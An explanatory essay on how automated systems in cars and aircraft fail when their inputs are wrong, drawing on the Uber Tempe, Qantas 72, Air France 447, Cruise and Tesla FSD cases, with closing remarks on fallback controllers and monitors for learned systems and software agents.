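In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

Uber's software gave each object a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, and predicted its path from the class and its earlier positions. It dropped those positions whenever the class changed. It was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. The table shows the main steps.

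| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop in time (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, after "unknown" | Stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | 8.4 |

The last column is calculated from the recorded speeds and assumes that the brakes act at once. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², so the car could have stopped if it had predicted her path 2.6 seconds before the impact. Her successive positions showed that she was moving towards the car's lane, however the software classified her. A comment on a system-safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, points out that a rule to avoid every object on a collision course, regardless of its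 class, would have needed those positions.

The software discarded good evidence, the woman's positions, and accepted each new label despite the labels being poor evidence. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, so when it could not identify her, it predicted that she would not move.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The worry had some basis. In the previous 18 months, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The figures don't show how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

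The delay probably mattered less than the lost positions. The car hit her at 63 km/h. Without the delay, the hardest permitted braking would have reduced that to about 28 km/h if the brakes had acted instantly. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h.

To judge the delay, we can work out how likely a hazard must be before braking at once does less harm than waiting. As an illustration, suppose a needless emergency stop does 1 unit of harm, hitting a pedestrian does 1,000, and braking at once halves the harm of a collision. Braking at once is then worthwhile if there is more than a 0.2% chance that the hazard is real. If a human driver would prevent 95% of such collisions anyway, braking at once prevents much less harm, and the threshold rises to about 4%.

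Uber's design relied on such a driver. But the NTSB found that the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. If she could intervene only during the other 66%, the threshold falls back to about 0.6%. The delay therefore made sense only if a person was almost always watching, or if very few alarms were real emergencies.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. The software now also brakes as hard as it is allowed to when it can't prevent a collision but can make it less severe. The old design ruled this out.

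### A filter with a time limit

On Qantas Flight 72 in October 2008, false data from one of three sensor units made an Airbus A330 pitch down over Western Australia. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, and most of the injured were passengers whose seatbelts were not fastened.

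The flight-control computers had a check for exactly this kind of fault. ATSB's *In-flight upset*, from Australia's accident investigator, describes how they handled the three angle-of-attack values:

1. If all three agreed, the computers used the average of the first two.
2. If the first or second differed greatly from the other two, the computers held a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.

A single brief spike did no harm because it was over before the hold ended. But the unit sent many spikes, and the check could not filter out a second spike that came 1.2 seconds after the first. When that happened, the computers commanded the nose down.

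Suppose the true angle was 2 degrees and the spike read 50. The average of the first two values would be 26 degrees, while the median of all three would still be 2. The other two units were working throughout, so a median would have ignored every spike. The hold had to end at some point, because a filter that rejects a changed value forever can keep rejecting a real change. The mistake was ending it after a fixed time instead of using the other two units to check whether the suspect value had recovered. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm, and ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the new one as unaffected by false data from any single unit.

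The old check was good by ordinary standards. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that investigators knew of no other such case in over 28 million flight hours. But that figure describes random faults. Anyone who knew about the 1.2 seconds and could forge the data could have produced the same result at will.

### Corruption after the sensors

Comparing sensors can't catch an error that arises later, inside the computer. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command from the crew. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) identifies it as a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark. A month later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A paper for ICAO, the UN aviation agency, describes the mechanism as a single event upset, in which radiation changes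 data held in a chip. The stray memory error in the prime-number test was of the same kind.

The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent within seconds. EASA, the European aviation regulator, still treated the flaw as urgent because, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025), airlines had to fit a sound version of the computer before flying the affected aircraft on 30 November. The Nation's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* reports that the vulnerability lay in one software standard, L104, which operators replaced with an updated one.

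The evidence for the cause is weaker than the size of the recall suggests. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* quotes EASA as calling the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Grounding aircraft on that evidence is still justified under the cost threshold, because a software change takes an airline a few hours, while a structural failure could kill everyone on board.

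### A simple controller in reserve

When a system can't work out which input or calculation to believe, it needs a fallback. One well-developed fallback is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers can verify. At each step:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
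2. A monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose the simple controller only brakes, at 7 m/s². At 72 km/h, a car then needs about 29 m to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 m between checks, so the simple controller has to take over once the gap to an obstacle shrinks to about 31 m. Until then, the complex controller can drive without restriction, and no error in it can cause a collision with a stationary obstacle.

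The guarantee covers errors in the complex controller but not errors in the monitor's inputs. If the distance sensor overstates the distance by 6 m, the car starts braking 6 m too late and hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h. So the monitor needs either a sensor that the complex controller's fault does not affect or a margin as large as the worst error the designer expects.

Uber's car had something close to such a reserve controller, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. These were real problems, but a design with a reserve controller has to solve them.

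Volvo simulated what its system would have done in Tempe, with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. In 17 of them the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to get past. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation probably overstates how well the system would have done. Volvo ran it and assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was travelling slightly faster than 69 km/h, the highest speed at which Volvo had designed the feature to work for pedestrians.

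### Stopping and pulling over

Braking is a good fallback only if a stopped car is safe. A car stopped in a live lane can cause a crash, so designers often prefer that it pull over after a collision. In October 2023, a car following this default badly injured a woman in San Francisco.

A car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarises Exponent's finding that the driverless car had detected, classified and tracked her correctly before the impact. She then fell mostly out of the LiDAR's view. Carrier Management (2024) describes how the car ran over her and stopped. It could have stayed there, but it misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision and moved off to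 pull over, dragging her about 6 m.

The car had better evidence than the collision classifier's output. It had been tracking a person just ahead and lost sight of her at the moment of impact. People do not normally leave a road that quickly, so she was most likely under the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that a side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, though the software only briefly detected them. The car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, where it had little to gain by moving.

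Suppose, again only for illustration, that staying in the lane does 1 unit of harm and moving with somebody under the car does 1,000. The car should then move only if the chance that somebody is there is below 0.1%. Suppose also that the classifier assigns a 99% probability to a side collision and 1% to a frontal one, and that half of all frontal collisions with pedestrians leave the person under the car. The chance that somebody is there is then 0.5%, so the car should stay where it is even if it no longer has a record of tracking someone.

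The answer could change on a motorway. If stopping in the fast lane does 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 9%, and a car with no sign of a pedestrian should move out of the way of traffic. No single default is safe everywhere, so even a fallback has to weigh some evidence.

### Handing over to a person

Many systems leave a human to decide how much weight to give inputs that may be wrong. On Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, the software correctly treated its inputs as unreliable and handed control to the pilots, but 228 people died.

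Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings began to disagree. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight-control system reacted as its designers intended. It rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switched to a degraded mode that relies on fewer inputs and offers fewer protections against leaving the range of safe flight. The pilots therefore lost some of those protections at the same moment as they lost the autopilot and reliable airspeed readings.

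The pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, partly because of startle and shock, according to the French investigation agency, BEA. The crew noticed that the speeds were wrong but never turned to the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic. BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists the crew's failure to connect the wrong speeds with that procedure among the steps that led to the accident.

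The procedure the crew missed relies on a prior. Pilots ignore the airspeed readings and set a nose angle and engine thrust that they know will give a safe speed. The aircraft had been cruising steadily, so leaving both nearly unchanged until the probes cleared would very probably have kept it safe. Software could have rejected the readings without giving up control, by holding these settings for a short time while alerting the crew to what had failed.

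A second rejection made things worse. At measured speeds below 60 knots, the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, so the stall warning, which depended on them, stopped in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back.

The Air France pilots were awake and trained, but they did not understand what had happened. Uber's operator was not watching and looked up only about a second before the impact. The car's alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. On the 737 MAX, Boeing had counted on the pilots to deal with a faulty MCAS. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators blamed, among other things, false assumptions about how pilots would respond. The Associated Press reports that nobody had told the Lion Air crew how to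 react quickly to such a fault.

Asking a person a question is a milder kind of handover, since the system keeps control while it waits. This is suitable only when waiting is safe. A car at 72 km/h travels 20 m for every second the person takes to answer.

### Cameras in poor visibility

A fallback also has to start in time, so the system must recognise when its inputs have become poor. US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's cars do this. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes under a driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

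NHTSA counted nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In those it reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also describes crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine.

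In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. ifeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying a report by the car website Electrek, says NHTSA asked Tesla on 2 July for more information, with an August deadline. NHTSA wanted everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and asked about a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still open in October.

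We can't tell from the nine crashes whether FSD does worse than human drivers in glare, because nobody has published how far it drives in such conditions. NHTSA also suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. But the crashes do show a weakness in relying on a camera system to detect when its own view is degraded. A blinded camera may produce an image that looks like an empty road, and there is no other kind of sensor to check it against. Radar copes much better with glare and dust, but adding it would help only if the software let radar override the cameras. The fusion models that Zhou and colleagues tested mostly kept relying on a blurred camera even though their radar data were sound.

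Even a timely alert helps only if the driver can respond. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports on a congressman's September 2026 letter, which cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Online videos are weak evidence of how common this is, but they make it hard for designers to rely on drivers paying attention.

### What carries over to learned systems

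Most of the faulty decisions in these accidents came from rules that engineers had written. FSD is the main exception, since Tesla has described its recent versions as neural networks that turn camera images into driving commands. Investigators could read the rule behind the 1.2-second hold on the Qantas aircraft, explain how it failed and check that the new algorithm did not share the flaw. A learned policy may contain an equally bad rule, but investigators could not find it by reading the code.

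Testing is a weak substitute for analyzing the design when failures are this rare. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in 28 million hours, a company would need about 84 million hours of operation without seeing it. Engineers support such claims by analyzing the design, but a neural network has very little design to analyze. Developers can estimate how often a learned system fails by replaying incidents, as Anthropic did with its models, but that rate may not hold for inputs nobody has tried.

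Learned systems also have defaults, but these come from training rather than from a deliberate choice, such as the Uber engineers' decision to treat unknown objects as stationary. To find out what a neural network does when half the image is missing or two sensors disagree, the designer has to test it on such inputs. The tests should also cover the fallback itself. The Cruise car's pullover was reasonable for the type of collision its software reported, so exposing the problem would have required a test in which the collision classifier was wrong.

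The Simplex design carries over well to learned controllers because the monitor requires only the network's proposed action and the machine's current state. It is harder to apply to a language model that handles email or payments, because engineers can't calculate whether an action is safe the way they can calculate a stopping distance. CaMeL's rules provide part of the same protection by using ordinary code to block an action regardless of the model's output.

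Unlike an aircraft, a software agent can usually stop with little harm. The exceptions are tasks that are dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a company's records from one database to another. An agent that deletes each old record as it copies it has no safe point at which to stop. If it copies everything first, has a separate program compare the two databases and only then deletes the originals, it can stop at any point before the deletion and lose only time.
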